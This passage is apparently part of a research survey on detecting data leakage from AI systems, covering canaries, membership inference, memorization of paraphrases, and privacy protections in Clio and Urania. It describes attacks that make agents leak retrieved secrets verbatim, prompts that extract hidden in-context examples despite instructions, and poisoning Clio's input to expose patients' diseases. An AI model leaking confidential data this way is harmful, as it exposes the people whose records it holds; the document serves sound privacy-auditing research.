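Huang and colleagues conclude that exact matching undercounts leaks that an attacker could use, including paraphrased ones. But in the one miss they print in full, the agent copied the secret code verbatim. The query asked for the exact private phrase in a draft about payments to vendors. The secret text included "Wire transfer approval phrase: HELIOS-TRANSFER-GAMMA", and the agent replied with only "HELIOS-TRANSFER-GAMMA". The exact-match rule apparently required the label as well. In another example, an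 agent printed a supplier code with its label, and the rule counted that as a match. A tripwire that searched for the code alone would have caught both.

The paper doesn't show the other eleven misses, so we don't know how many were real paraphrases. There may have been few, because many of the secrets in the printed examples are codes, badge numbers and passphrases, which can't be paraphrased and so can serve as their own sentinels. The Leeds memo is a harder case because its secret is an event, which can be described in many ways.

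The attack prompts also encouraged exact copying by asking for "exact", "verbatim" or "raw json" output, depending on the agent. When the researchers removed such cues from the prompts for the tool-using agent, it leaked in at most 7% of trials, and with several models it never leaked. But they counted those leaks by exact matching, and the 200 outputs they read came from the main attacks. If an agent had paraphrased a secret in reply to an ordinary question, neither check would have caught it. The 88% figure applies to attackers who demand the original wording and is probably too high for a curious customer who asks the assistant about jobs in Leeds.

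The agent with the document store often leaked only some of what it retrieved. It usually retrieved two items per question. It leaked at least one of them in 80% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, but leaked everything it had retrieved in at most 21%. When it retrieved four items, one model leaked something in every trial but everything in fewer than 6%. A single sentinel in one document will therefore often be in a part that didn't leak. The document owner would do better to put a different sentinel in every document, or in every passage if the system retrieves passages separately.

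### Memory for wording and memory for facts

Paraphrase can also happen before training, for example when a company trains a model on emails that discuss the Leeds closure in many different words. Whether a sentinel helps then depends on what the model retains from those emails.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token canaries in training data, along with altered copies of each. They tested how well the trained model's probabilities separated the planted canaries from others they had held back, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. If an altered copy is worth 0.5, two of them strengthen the model's memory of the original as much as one exact copy. The table gives the values for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

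| Altered copy of a 100-token canary | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

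A model can memorize a text even from considerably altered copies. The researchers call this a mosaic because the model pieces the text together from overlapping fragments. But memorization depends mostly on the wording. A copy with 15 tokens of random junk strengthened the model's memory of the original more than any of the fluent paraphrases did. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's had the largest effect and also stayed closest to the original, keeping an average of 29 of its four-token phrases, compared with 8 for Llama's.

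This appears to count against the worry about paraphrase, since rewriting a secret before training should largely protect it if models memorize wording and not meaning. The main reason for doubt is that the experiment tests whether the model recognizes the original wording, not whether someone could get the facts by asking. The models were also small, with between one and three billion parameters, and far weaker than today's. The researchers say that larger models, trained from scratch, might retain more of the meaning.

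*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint about whether facts survive rewording. In the team's initial experiments, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked the personas reflected in the chats. The team therefore included such chats among the texts they inserted into ordinary web text to train models of up to eight billion parameters. They also trained models on paraphrases of the inserted texts, which would allow a more direct test. If facts do survive rewording, training on a paraphrase could teach a model what a sentence says while doing little to help it memorize the sentence itself.

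That combination would be bad for exact-match tripwires, and a random sentinel would make it worse. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a model must train on a sequence repeatedly to memorize it word for word, and shuffled, unstructured sequences are harder to memorize than normal text. A random sentinel is about as unstructured as text can be, so its owner has to repeat it many times for a model to memorize it.

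A repeated canary may be removed before training, because developers often delete repeated passages, typically any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested a way around this in an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory*. They planted ten versions of a 100-token canary, each with a few tokens changed, and measured the chance that their test would rank a planted canary above an unplanted one (0.5 is guessing). Ten exact copies scored 0.90, ten versions with four changed tokens each scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. If the four changes are evenly spaced, the versions no longer share a run of 50 tokens, so deduplication should not remove them. The owner of the Leeds memo could do the same by varying the text around the reference and keeping the reference intact.

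Exact matching also misses near-copies when developers use it to clean their data. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a large public training set, and estimated that passages occurring word for word about 1,000 times each had around 4,000 more near-copies within 14 edits. They calculated that removing repeated 50-token runs would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage within 20 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ only in the name and a few details. Similarly, deleting every page that contains a benchmark's identifier can miss pages where someone has posted slightly changed questions without the identifier.

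Paraphrases of the Leeds memo can't reinforce a model's memory of its reference, K7Q2-XV9M-41TD, because the reference can't be reworded. The company could instead plant a distinctive sentence in ordinary English, and ten close paraphrases of it might leave as strong a trace as three exact copies. But the trace would be in the model's probabilities, so a program that scans the model's answers for a fixed string wouldn't find it.

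## Can an observer tell that a record was used without seeing it repeated?

An observer can often tell that a record was used, because training on a text usually makes a model assign that text a higher probability, even if the model never prints it. Membership inference tests for this change. It works best on canaries that the tester planted and on text that the model was trained on several times. It usually can't show whether a model was trained once on an ordinary document, and paraphrasing the document can make it fail.

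### From a score to a verdict

Suppose the Leeds manufacturer fine-tunes its assistant on internal emails and wants to know how much the assistant retains. The security staff write 1,000 canaries of the form "The codename for this review is marble otter", each ending in a different random pair of words. They add a random 500 to the training data (the members) and hold back the other 500 (the non-members). Because the split is random, the only systematic difference between the two groups should be whether the assistant was trained on them.

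After training, the staff give the model the opening words and measure how probable it finds each codename *c*. They repeat this with a reference model, ideally a copy of the assistant fine-tuned on the same emails without the canaries. The score is the difference:

*s*(*c*) = log Pr(*c* | trained model) − log Pr(*c* | reference model).

Here are two invented results, using natural logarithms.

| Codename | Trained model | Reference model | Score |
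|---|---|---|---|
| "marble otter" (planted) | −12 | −18 | 6 |
| "green apple" (kept back) | −9.5 | −10 | 0.5 |

"Green apple" is more probable than "marble otter" under both the trained model and the reference model because it is a common phrase. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's removes that effect. "Marble otter" is e⁶, or about 400, times more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, while "green apple" is only about 1.6 times more probable.

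The staff then choose a threshold. If only five of the 500 kept-back canaries score above 4, a threshold of 4 gives a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. "Marble otter" passes this threshold. If 150 of the 500 planted canaries pass, the true-positive rate (TPR) is 30% and the advantage is 0.29.

An exact-match tripwire would probably have missed "marble otter". The phrase has a probability of e⁻¹² under the trained model, so even someone who typed the opening words would see it only about once in 163,000 attempts. Membership inference can detect that the phrase was used in training by measuring its probability once in each model. Testers without access to the probabilities can sometimes use other output that training affects, such as synthetic data.

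Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC covers every threshold, so a test can have a good AUC and still catch very few members at a strict threshold. For an accusation against a developer, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate matters more.

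### Canaries that are easier to detect

The choice of canary can change the result more than tenfold. Panda, Tang and colleagues (*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned ten small models on conversations in which people describe themselves. Each canary was an ordinary passage with one extra token at the end, and the models saw each planted canary about once. The researchers used only the trained model's probability for the extra token, without a reference model. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for two of the models.

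| The extra token | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in earlier work | 4.2% | 44.2% |
| Rare in the training data | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| Unlikely to follow the token before it | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| Unlikely according to a model | 7.2% | 39.2% |
| Newly added to the model's vocabulary | 49.6% | 28.2% |

The new token did so well on Qwen because a model stores a separate row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training never updates the row for a token that appears only in canaries, so training on that token even once greatly changes how the model processes it. The new token beat the random one on nine of the ten models, all except Llama.

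Only a model's developer can add tokens to its vocabulary, but whoever wrote the Leeds memo could use rare words or a longer string instead. On the smallest GPT-2 model, increasing the number of random tokens from one to eight raised the true positive rate from 4.4% to 24.8%.

Panda and colleagues argue that developers who test only with random canaries will underestimate what their models leak. That seems right, but no real email contains a token new to the model, so the 49.6% figure doesn't mean that half of the company's emails would be detectable. The figure also comes from training that graded the model only on the final token. When the researchers graded every token, as developers do in pretraining, the TPR on Qwen fell to 13.2% for new tokens and 0.8% for random ones, which is no better than guessing.

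Whether a model memorizes a canary also depends on the surrounding text. In the OpenAI experiments described earlier, models often memorized a code when they had to produce it unaided, but not when they could copy it from their input. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested inputs that contained the code in binary or in a cipher that replaced digits with fruit names. A model could decode such an input, but this was harder than copying. These models generally memorized more than those that saw the plain code and less than those that saw no code.

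The two extremes differed widely for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that the researchers trained to classify bank customers' questions. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances of a visible code, but reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 appearances when the code was blanked out of the input. A tester who planted only visible codes could therefore wrongly conclude that the model hardly memorizes anything.

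Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing a trained model under three conditions, with the code present in the input, with it blanked out, and with a different code in its place. A model that outputs the replacement is copying from the input, while one that outputs the original code when it is blanked out has memorized it.

Canaries also affect one another. When every canary appeared four times, GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure was 3.36, but canaries that appeared four times alongside more frequent ones reached the maximum. A low reading for one set of canaries is therefore weak evidence that other secrets are safe, even if those secrets appear just as often.

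### Canaries in a prompt

An observer can also test for an in-context secret without the model's probabilities. The method of Choi and colleagues hides a canary among the examples in a prompt half of the time, then asks the model a carefully worded question. One version tells the model to output a certain label if the canary is present in its instructions and something else if it isn't. A tripwire that searches the answer for the canary finds nothing, because the answer can reveal the canary's presence with a single ordinary word.

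The researchers compared three kinds of canary: random hexadecimal characters, strings of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". They ran 100 trials for each combination of canary and question on Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 models. The hexadecimal strings generally gave the most accurate results, though one question worked less well with them on Llama. This is a slight drawback, because false statements most resemble a real secret like the Leeds closure.

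For tasks with free-text answers, the researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate answers given with the canary from answers given without it. They also tested systems whose instructions told the model not to reveal its examples. Simpler attacks failed against these defenses, but the researchers' attack consistently succeeded, so a defense that passes a weak test may still leak.

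### The dispute over pretraining data

A tester who plants canaries controls which ones the model sees, but an author who suspects that a developer trained on their articles has to find non-members (texts the model wasn't trained on) afterwards. Early studies often chose them by date. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members, and several attacks appeared to tell the two groups apart.

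But articles from 2023 differ from older ones in many ways unrelated to training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that other researchers trained a classifier on WikiMIA using only word counts, without consulting a language model. It had a true positive rate of 94.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best real attack on the benchmark. An attack could therefore score well on WikiMIA by detecting an article's age.

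In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of dates. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and took members and non-members from the same sources and period. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onward, the same attack scored 0.796.

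There are two proposed explanations for the poor results. The first is that models train on an enormous amount of text and see most of it only about once, so each document leaves little trace. The second is that documents overlap, which makes it harder to distinguish those in the training set from those outside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word phrases in a Wikipedia article outside the training set also appeared in the training set.

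Another possibility was that the attacks were too weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack, LiRA, checks whether the suspect model's score on a record more closely resembles the scores of reference models trained with that record or those of models trained without it.

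LiRA clearly beat guessing, so weak attacks were part of the problem. But under typical training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. LiRA's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a record and how easily they could extract it. The two methods seem to measure different things, so a company can't use a good result on one as a substitute for the other.

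Researchers in 2026 have mostly confirmed this with cleaner comparisons. Wang and colleagues took a model partway through training and compared text already used in training with text due to be used next. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups shouldn't differ in date or topic. None of the six attacks they tried on Pythia models did significantly better than chance, though they did not have the resources to run attacks like LiRA. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched text from the training data with text outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The best of their 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, scores changed by as much as 0.42.

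### One document or many

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's own version of the model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

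Seeing a new document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it varies so much between documents that it rarely shows whether a particular one was seen. The AUC was 0.767, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of seen ones.

Suppose an investigator applies that test to 100,000 documents, of which the model used 200. It flags about eight of the 200 and 998 of the rest, so more than 99% of the accusations are false. A refined score that allows for the noise in each document raised the true-positive rate to 8.8%, too little to change the conclusion.

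Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single record, because the noise averages out. The mean difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. Over 13 pairs, the average difference is about 0.71 × √13 ≈ 2.6 standard errors above zero, which gives the investigator an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. Detection also improves when a record is repeated in the training data. For scientific papers, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one appearance to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although these figures come from only about 100 pairs at each level.

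These results depend on having a good reference model. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. With a public checkpoint from before the final stage of training as the reference, the investigator would need 87 pairs, compared with 13 for the ideal reference. With a model retrained on the same data in a different order, the investigator would need only 14, but few outsiders could obtain a commercial developer's data to train one.

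The non-members, which are records not used in training, must also resemble the suspected records. Training on some arXiv papers made the model assign higher probability to other arXiv papers that the researchers had never inserted. This shift was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. An investigator who compared suspected papers with unrelated text could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for proof of copying.

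Shorter texts may need far more repetition to be detected. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that the signal for single sentences is flat from one copy to 1,000 and appears only above that. The difference from the OLMo experiment probably comes from the quality of the reference and the amount of text, since a sentence has only a few dozen tokens to average over.

The Leeds manufacturer would therefore struggle to prove that an AI provider had trained on a single memo. It would have a better chance with a few dozen memos if it had written them in matched pairs, sent the provider one from each pair at random and kept the other private. It would also need access to the token probabilities from the provider's model, and a similar model to use as a reference.

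### When the wording changes

Even a perfect membership test can only determine whether the model saw a particular record. The tester must already have that record, just as a tripwire's owner must know the sentinel, so the test can't discover what else leaked.

The test also depends on the record's wording. Duan and colleagues note that anyone interested in "Product launch in Q2, 2025" would be equally interested in "Q2 2025 release". Yet when they replaced one random token in passages from the training data, a score based on the model's loss (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) flagged none of the altered passages, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of passages the model had not been trained on. A random token looks out of place, so this is a harsh test. But when they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, a score using a reference model still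 flagged only 4.0% of the altered scientific papers and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia articles, both below the 10% rate for text the model had never seen.

The same thing happens if the developer trains on a paraphrase and the tester holds the original. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on paraphrased documents sharply reduced membership signals, although the models' internal representations of meaning remained stable. In experiments with GPT-2, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise found that paraphrases with the same meaning but different tokens barely changed the model's loss on the original. This fits the earlier finding that a paraphrase strengthens a model's memory of a text much less than an exact copy does. A developer who wants to hide its sources could therefore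 train on paraphrases of them.

Close copies cause the opposite error, a false alarm. *Near-Duplicate Families* reports that a test calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly identified 80% to 92% of certain news articles as part of the training data, because that data contained near-copies of them. In a copyright case, this could lead to a false accusation. It might not matter to the manufacturer, since a slightly reworded draft of the Leeds memo contains the same secret.

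### Testing variants that keep the meaning

Some researchers have tried to make membership tests less dependent on one exact string. A common approach is to replace a few words of a text *x* with words of similar meaning, producing *n* neighbors, and compare losses:

score(*x*) = loss(*x*) − average loss of the *n* neighbors.

A strongly negative score means that the model assigns the original a much higher probability than variants with nearly the same meaning. Glänte (2025), in *Semantically Aware Attacks on Text-based Models*, added this comparison to an existing attack and used the model's loss on each token to decide which words to replace. On six parts of the Pile, these changes often modestly raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate but barely affected the AUC.

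Despite its name, this kind of semantic membership inference still tests for wording. It uses the neighbors as a baseline to measure how much more probability the model assigns to the original phrasing. A model trained on a thorough paraphrase might not assign the original any more probability than its neighbors.

Glänte also describes a more ambitious test, which he considered too difficult for the project. The tester would try many values of *x* in "John Doe's location is *x*" and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. The manufacturer could compare "The Leeds plant will close in March" with the same sentence for each of the other eleven months. This test could detect the fact however the training data had worded it, but a model might also rank March highest because of public news about the company.

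Some attacks appear to withstand paraphrasing. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports little or no decline in performance when the researchers reworded the test passages. However, they measured this on WikiMIA, where the attack may have been detecting dates rather than membership, since a paraphrased article from 2023 still discusses events from 2023.

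*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) presents attacks for documents retrieved into a prompt. These generally work better than older attacks on paraphrased text but worse on exact text, so a tester who doesn't know whether the wording has changed would have to run both kinds.

### Marking a text through its paraphrase

A data owner can mark text in advance by choosing one paraphrase over others, without adding a strange string or a false fact. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) propose this method, called SPECTRA, in *Perturb Your Data*.

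The owner first has a language model write ten paraphrases of each document. A second model, which has never seen any of them, gives each version a score based on how surprising it finds the least expected tokens. The owner favors paraphrases that score about the same as the original, publishes one and keeps the original private. To test a suspect model later, the owner computes the ratio

*r* = score of the published paraphrase / score of the private original

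under both the suspect model and the second model. The scores are negative and move toward zero after training. Suppose both versions score −0.80 under the second model, so that *r* = 1. If the suspect model trained on the published version, it might score that version at −0.72 and the original at −0.80, giving *r* = 0.9. One such drop means little, but the owner can run a statistical test across hundreds of documents.

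The researchers planted datasets of 500 documents, each less than 0.001% of the training data, and continued training a model on 5 billion tokens. With that much training, standard membership scores had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56 on a small Pythia model. SPECTRA detected every dataset that the researchers had used and raised no false alarms on the unused ones. The p-values for the two groups differed by at least nine orders of magnitude. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the data.)

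Unlike a reference number, this method would let the manufacturer's memos read normally and leave no string for a thief to delete. But it can show only that a model trained on a collection, not which memo it saw, and it requires token probabilities from the suspect model. It also depends on the published wording, so a developer who paraphrases the documents again before training may well erase the mark while keeping the news about Leeds.

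## What leaks through summaries, statistics and synthetic data?

Ten employees earn £61,000 on average. One of them leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the average for the remaining nine is £58,000. Anyone who sees both figures can work out what the leaver earned:

(10 × £61,000) − (9 × £58,000) = £610,000 − £522,000 = £88,000.

Statisticians call this a differencing attack. Neither average contains any text from the leaver's payroll record, so a search for a sentinel in that record or for "88,000" would find nothing. A rule against publishing averages for fewer than five people would have allowed both averages.

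### From statistics back to records

With enough statistics, an attacker can reconstruct most of a database, even if every answer is slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved this in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. Suppose the Leeds manufacturer's personnel system records whether each of 200 employees is on a redundancy list. The system hides individual entries but returns the number of people on the list in any group, with an error of up to five.

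An attacker collects the answers for every possible group, then looks for any list of 200 yeses and noes that fits all of them to within five. Any such list must get at least 180 of the 200 entries right. Among the people it wrongly marks as yes, the true count is zero, so the system's answer for that group was at most five. The attacker's list counts everyone in the group as yes and must come within five of that answer, so the group contains at most ten people. The same reasoning allows at most ten people wrongly marked as no. In general, errors of up to *E* in the answers leave the attacker with at most 4*E* mistakes.

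Nobody could ask about all 2²⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. For a large database of *n* people, asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly all the entries, if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √*n*. A system that answers that many questions must therefore make larger errors to protect its records. The same applies to an AI assistant that answers questions about staff numbers, and its log would contain only ordinary counts.

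Averages can also reveal that someone took part in a study. Medical researchers used to publish how common each of many thousands of genetic variants was among patients with a disease. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone who has a person's DNA profile can use such figures to test whether that person was in the group. For each variant they computed

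*D* = |person − population| − |person − group|,

where "person" is 0, 0.5 or 1 for someone with zero, one or two copies of the variant, and the other two terms are its frequencies in the general population and in the group. If the person has two copies, and the frequencies are 0.400 and 0.401, then *D* = 0.600 − 0.599 = 0.001.

One such difference can't show whether someone is a member, but over tens of thousands of variants, a member's differences tend to be positive and the noise averages out. The method could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture, and the US National Institutes of Health withdrew similar aggregate data from open access. Membership tests on language models combine weak signals in the same way, but a short memo has only a few dozen tokens, compared with the thousands of measurements in a DNA profile.

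### Summaries that quote their sources

Companies that run chatbots often study how people use them, without reading everyone's conversations, by sorting similar conversations into clusters and publishing a short summary of each cluster. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether these summaries leak sentinels, which were made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses or unusual phrases. It used 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, and each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a sentinel. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained sentinels.

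The summaries were extractive, meaning they quoted examples from the cluster. In 50 of the 52 clusters (96.2%), a sentinel appeared in the summary, so a company that published these summaries would expose somebody in nearly every one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted sentinels (2.8%) leaked, because each summary quoted very few conversations. Mehta notes that high leakage is expected when summaries copy users' text, and recommends building summaries from keywords instead.

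Mehta then added two defenses: withholding summaries of clusters with fewer than 25 conversations, and redacting anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a ZIP code or a sentinel. Measured leakage fell to zero, but 22 of the 54 summaries were lost.

Mehta didn't test the defenses separately, but the counts suggest that redaction prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained sentinels, 1,699 in total. Only two of the clusters with sentinels didn't leak in the first run, so if both runs formed the same clusters, at least 30 of these 32 would have leaked without redaction.

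The zero is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of leakage. Mehta's leak detector searched for exact copies of the sentinels and for text matching a short list of patterns, and the redaction program deleted the same kinds of strings, so the result shows that the program removed what it was written to remove. If 30 employees of the Leeds manufacturer had asked a chatbot about the closure, the summary "Staff at a Leeds factory asked about redundancy pay before a March closure" would pass both defenses, because it contains no listed pattern and describes a large enough cluster, and the detector would report no leak. Mehta acknowledges that redaction misses paraphrases and descriptions that point to one person.

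Aggregate statistics can't leak a string, but they can reveal a secret, as the two payroll averages revealed a salary. Mehta suggests publishing only aggregates for especially sensitive subjects, arguing that they can't leak individual identifiers, but this wouldn't prevent that kind of inference.

### Clio's layers of protection

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, protects privacy in several stages. A small model first writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other personal details. A program clusters the descriptions and discards small clusters. A larger model then summarizes each remaining cluster, and another model rates how well the summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5. Clio removes summaries that score 1 or 2.

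Apart from the minimum cluster size, these protections depend on models following instructions, so Anthropic has to test how well they work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, found no clusters with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations. The strength of that result depends on the number of clusters, which is much smaller than the number of conversations. With 100 independent clusters, for example, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 3% on the share containing private data. The bound would apply only to conversations like those audited.

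*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a harder case, in which an attacker adds conversations to the data to make the summaries reveal more. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chatbot conversations from a public dataset, plus a synthetic conversation about a patient's illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and saw only the finished summaries.

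With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary clearly matched the patient, answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. Part of the problem was in the first layer, where the short descriptions should have left out personal details but still included the patient's age in 22% of cases and the disease in 49%.

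Larger datasets offered more protection. In a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attacker's success rate fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. The few answers the attacker gave with the larger dataset were still all correct, so a few patients remained fully exposed.

Across four families of models, the cautious attacker extracted diseases from 163 summaries, and the privacy-rating model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, with the explanation that they contained no names or locations and that the ages, genders and symptoms were common. Details that may be harmless alone can together identify a patient to someone who already knows a little about that patient.

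These experiments used a local copy of Clio and invented patients, so they don't show that anyone has stolen data from the real system. When the researchers reported their findings, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described mitigations it was exploring. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions run studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and conducted an additional privacy audit of the data it shared. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the outside auditors could not re-identify any users. They object that the audit did not consider attackers who add their own conversations, and that wider access gives more people a reason to try. The audit therefore can't rule out this attack, though it is reassuring about the ones it covered.

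### Urania's mathematical guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is designed so that privacy does not depend on how well a model follows instructions. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords, all from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds random noise to the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the positions of the cluster centers. The model that summarizes a cluster receives only the keywords that rank highest after the noise is added, so it has no sentence from a conversation to repeat.

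This gives Urania differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any output. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Noise of this kind distorts an average less in a large dataset. Hiding whether a total includes an £88,000 salary takes noise of roughly that size. Noise of £88,000 would shift the average salary of ten employees by £8,800, making the figure nearly useless, but would shift the average for 10,000 employees by less than £9.

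Urania's summaries become vaguer as the privacy protection gets stronger. At the weakest setting Liu and colleagues tested, the summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. At the strictest, they covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania put the conversation in a cluster named "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

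Liu and colleagues also tried to detect leaks directly. They generated 100 synthetic conversations, including one about a sensitive medical subject, and omitted that one from half of their 200 runs. A detector then guessed whether the sensitive conversation had been included, based on its similarity to the published summaries. The detector's AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With so few runs, chance could easily shift either figure by 0.04, so this is weak evidence that Urania leaks less.

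The stronger argument for Urania is its proof, but the proof guarantees little if ε is large. The leak test used an ε of 21, which would allow one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. With an ε of 50, it was between 58% and 100%. The noise evidently helps in practice even when the proof guarantees almost nothing. Kairouz worked on both papers, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

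Google has since used a much stricter setting. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. The total ε for all their aggregate statistics was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. As an extra precaution, they dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

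Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a user who has many. If someone discusses an illness in 40 conversations, the effective ε across them could be 40 times as large. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

### Traces in synthetic text

A company can also release synthetic records in place of real ones. It fine-tunes a model on the real records, then has the model write new ones in the same style. The Leeds manufacturer might do this to give a software contractor 100,000 realistic emails for testing. A search of the synthetic emails for K7Q2-XV9M-41TD would almost certainly find nothing, but the real emails could still have left detectable traces in them.

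In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested for such traces using only the synthetic text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on sentences from movie reviews and, separately, on news articles. They planted about half of 1,000 canaries in the training data, 12 times each, and had the model generate as many synthetic records as there were real ones.

Their best test counts how often each pair of neighboring words occurs in the synthetic text, then uses the counts to estimate the probability of a canary. It divides that estimate by the average estimate from four other synthetic datasets, made by models trained on different selections of the canaries. If each of the 49 word pairs in a 50-word canary is 2% more probable in the synthetic text than in the comparison text, no reader would notice, but the ratio for the whole canary is 1.02⁴⁹ ≈ 2.6.

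When the canaries came from the same source as the real data, the test had an AUC of 0.74 for movie reviews and 0.68 for news. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unplanted canaries, it caught 10.4% of the planted ones in the movie reviews and 5.0% in the news.

Keeping the model private did offer some protection. A test with access to the model's probabilities had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99 on the same canaries. In another comparison, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

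The synthetic text contained very little copying. In one experiment with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 word pairs from each planted canary appeared in the synthetic text, compared with 28.0 for unplanted canaries. Hardly any eight-word phrases from either group appeared. Looking for synthetic records with a similar meaning didn't work well, with AUCs of only 0.59 and 0.57. The useful evidence was small changes in word frequencies across the whole dataset.

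Random sentinels are especially poor at revealing this kind of leakage. Meeus and colleagues found that the model memorized stranger canaries better, but very strange ones left almost no trace in the synthetic text. A model writing a movie review is unlikely to produce a string of random words. Canaries that began with ordinary text and ended with something unusual often worked best. On the movie reviews, a 50-word canary with 30 ordinary words raised the AUC to 0.76.

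### A second model as the detector

Word pairs capture only some of the ways a record can influence synthetic text. A record might, for example, make a topic slightly more common without making any particular pair of words stand out. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to detect these subtler effects.

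They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on about 466,000 emails from Enron, after replacing some of them with canaries. They then had it write 100,000 synthetic emails and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. The second model was never trained on the real emails, but its training could combine faint traces of them from thousands of synthetic ones. They scored each canary as in the previous section, with the original model as the reference, and compared 3,000 planted canaries with 3,000 they had held back.

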